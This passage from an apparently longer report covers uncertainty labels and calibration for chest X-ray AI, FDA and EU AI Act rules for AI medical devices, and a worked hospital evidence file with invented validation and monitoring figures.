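None of these documents sets a maximum calibration error, and a single limit for all uses would be hard to defend. A model with a low average error may still be badly calibrated near the probability at which doctors decide to act, so a hospital is better off limiting the error around its own decision threshold.

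### Whether every result should carry an uncertainty statement

The main argument for an uncertainty statement is that a diagnosis alone doesn't show how probable it is. A model that outputs "effusion" at any probability above 50% gives the same answer at 51% and 99%, but a doctor may need a much higher probability to drain fluid from a patient's chest than to order an ultrasound. *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, notes that relying on AI too much or too little can harm patients. An accurate uncertainty statement could help with both problems.

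However, if nobody has checked the statement against local images, it may lead clinicians to review confident but wrong answers less carefully. Such answers were common in the retinal and endoscopy studies.

Extra information may also slow radiologists down. The Thai radiologists read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day. If reading an uncertainty label took three seconds, the labels would add about a minute and a half a day. If the model marked a fifth of the X-rays as uncertain and each of these took two extra minutes, that would add about 12 minutes, so most of the delay would come from what radiologists do in response to the label. A cluttered display would take more time than the label itself. One Thai radiologist found separate heatmaps for every tiny finding annoying, and an AI expert pointed out that one extra click per image means 100 more clicks over 100 images.

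Labelling only uncertain cases would reduce the clutter, but readers may then take a missing label as reassurance, as they seem to have done with unmarked cancers in the mammography experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues. A hospital that uses such labels therefore also needs to know the error rate among unlabelled cases.

Doctors outside radiology may also see the label. For *Implementation of AI in radiology* (2025), Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues surveyed 169 German physicians who refer patients to radiology. Their premise was that successful use of AI depends largely on these physicians' trust and acceptance. A family doctor who reads "uncertain" in a radiology report may think the radiologist was unsure of the diagnosis. The report should make clear whether the uncertainty is the model's or the radiologist's, or leave out the model's label once a radiologist has settled the question.

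The case for storing an uncertainty score for every patient is stronger than the case for displaying it. A hospital can record the scores without showing them, compare them with final diagnoses, and display them once it knows how often the AI is wrong at each score level. This delays the display and requires reliable diagnoses for a sample of patients, but it avoids asking clinicians to rely on a score whose error rate nobody knows.

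### FDA guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The 67-page draft applies to a product's whole life, from development to use, and covers the user interface, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers are expected to test performance across representative populations and monitor products after sale for problems such as drift.

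The guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version became a top priority for fiscal 2027, so FDA aims to finish it within 12 months.

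FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding on manufacturers. Testing across representative populations can also miss a hospital's equipment, because a group of patients can represent a country's mix of ages and ethnic backgrounds even if all their X-rays come from one maker's machines. A hospital should therefore ask which machines and software versions the vendor tested, and should not take marketing clearance as evidence that these included the hospital's own.

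A second document, on *predetermined change control plans*, is final. Such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to its AI, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission. FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024; FDA's own list) and issued the current version in August 2025.

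A plan of this kind could help with scanner variation. A manufacturer might, for example, get advance agreement to retrain a model on images from a new type of detector if the retrained model passes stated tests. But an update that improves average accuracy may also shift the model's scores, and a hospital's local threshold may no longer suit them. Hospitals therefore need to know which model version produced each result and when the model changed, so the section on version control added in the 2024 version matters to them.

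FDA has discussed uncertainty more directly for generative AI, which can draft whole reports and may give different answers to the same question. In August, FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on such devices. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, future tests might examine whether a device explains uncertainty and performs consistently for the patients expected to use it. A device can explain its uncertainty fluently even when its estimate is poor, and fluent explanations have made clinicians more confident in wrong answers. A useful test would also compare the stated uncertainty with the actual error rate.

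The paper sets no requirements, but chest X-ray products are already close to needing them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray findings, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation supports development and review but does not permit sale.

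### The EU AI Act and its new dates

In its 2024 text, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. In the instructions for use, manufacturers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 13 also requires them to list any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

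A change of scanner is a foreseeable circumstance, so a manufacturer should be able to tell buyers how its model performs on different scanners. But the articles don't define "appropriate" or set out a test for scanner variation. They also don't require calibrated probabilities or an uncertainty score for each patient, so a manufacturer could report an AUROC and sensitivity for each scanner and leave out calibration.

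An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gives manufacturers of medical devices longer to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

The date for medical devices had been 2 August 2027. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the extra year applies to devices that are AI systems, or use AI as a safety component, and that need assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products under EU law). The German trade article *Medizin-KI* suggests that stand-alone diagnostic apps might instead face the December 2027 date. Mondaq's reading is more convincing for a chest X-ray model, because diagnostic software can count as a medical device without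 a physical component.

The Omnibus also leaves some duties undecided. EU medical device law already covers safety and performance, and the European Commission can limit overlapping AI Act requirements where that law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the specifics. Until it does, manufacturers cannot be sure which robustness tests they will have to document under the AI Act and which their existing device files will cover.

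A separate reform could change which products have these duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to medical device law that would lower the risk class of some software, according to the medical technology chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Software that no longer needed a notified body would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices. The proposal would also let manufacturers rely more on published studies and computer-based tests. If such tests include artificially degraded images, good results may not carry over to images from another site.

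### An evidence file for a chest X-ray model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that detects pleural effusion. The hospital has two fixed X-ray machines and a mobile one for patients who cannot leave their beds, and it takes 150 chest X-rays a day. The figures below are invented, but a hospital could produce each of them from its own records.

The vendor supplies the first part of the file, which lists the machines and software versions used in its tests, the share of images the model rejects, the current model version, and any changes the vendor may make under a pre-agreed plan. The contract requires the vendor to give notice before each update.

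The hospital then runs the model on 2,000 stored X-rays, one per patient. Two radiologists who cannot see the model's output decide which patients have an effusion, and a third settles disagreements. The results should appear separately for each machine:

| Machine | X-rays | Effusions | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed A | 900 | 60 | 92% (82–96%) | 95% |
| Fixed B | 700 | 50 | 90% (79–96%) | 94% |
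| Bedside | 400 | 90 | 78% (68–85%) | 88% |

The overall sensitivity of 85% understates the model's sensitivity on the fixed machines and overstates it on the bedside one. Bedside patients are usually sicker and lie in different positions, so the machine itself may not be the cause of the difference. The difference still matters for deciding where to use the model.

The next step is to plot a local calibration curve. Of 148 X-rays with an average predicted probability of 70%, only 50 (34%) show an effusion. Of 140 X-rays with an average of 95%, 120 (86%) show one. Across the whole set, the model's probabilities add up to about 320 effusions, but there are only 200. This could happen if effusions are rarer at this hospital than in the training images. The hospital could use half the cases to correct the probabilities and the other half to check the correction. It should not show clinicians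 the percentages until it has done both.

The file also shows what happens when the model passes its least certain cases to a radiologist:

| Passed to a radiologist | Answered by the model | Wrong answers | Error rate | Missed effusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 148 | 7.4% | 30 |
| 200 (10%) | 1,800 | 81 | 4.5% | 20 |
| 360 (18%) | 1,640 | 32 | 2.0% | 12 |
| 800 (40%) | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 8 |

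Passing 18% of the cases to a radiologist prevents 18 missed effusions and takes 20 readings for each one. Raising the share to 40% prevents only four more misses and takes 110 readings for each, so 18% looks like a reasonable choice. But if nine of the 12 remaining misses come from the bedside machine, the model is missing a tenth of the effusions there with high confidence, and the hospital should have a radiologist read every bedside X-ray.

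The hospital can now tell clinicians that "uncertain" means the model's uncorrected probability of effusion is between 10% and 90%. In the local test, 360 X-rays received this label. The model was wrong on 32% of them, and about one in five showed an effusion. It was wrong on 2% of the X-rays without the label. A clinician who knows these figures can judge what to do, which is difficult with only the word "uncertain" or a coloured warning.

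Someone then has to read the uncertain cases, about 27 a day if there are 150 X-rays. That is close to the number of chest X-rays one of the Thai radiologists reads in a full day. The file lists who reads these cases during the day, at night and at weekends, and how soon. It gives the same details for images that the model rejects. If a radiologist already reads every X-ray, the label adds no readings and can be used to move some X-rays up the queue.

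In a shadow deployment, a hospital runs the model silently on new patients for a few weeks before anyone relies on its output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among FDA's ideas for testing generative devices, between tests on stored data and full clinical studies. Shadow deployment is just as useful for an ordinary classifier, because it can reveal slow connections, missing files and images that the stored data did not include.

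The last part of the file describes when the hospital stops using the model's answers. A new detector, a change in image processing or a new model version should trigger this automatically for the affected machines. The hospital then repeats the test on about 500 new X-rays, which would include about 50 effusions if one patient in ten has one. The busiest machine would need about a week to produce that many X-rays.

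Unannounced changes are harder to catch. Out of 1,050 X-rays a week, the model should mark about 189 as uncertain, and chance alone will rarely take that number below 152 or above 226. If the count falls outside that range, the model is paused until someone finds the cause. Radiologists also reread 200 X-rays a month that the model labelled clear with high confidence. They expect to find one or two missed effusions, and if they find six or more, the model is stopped.

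Chance alone would produce six or more missed effusions in fewer than one month in 100. But if the rate of missed effusions tripled, it would still take about three months on average for this check to lead the hospital to stop the model. A hospital that finds this too slow can reread more X-rays or accept more false alarms. The file names the person who can switch the model off. Once it is off, radiologists read every X-ray without its output.
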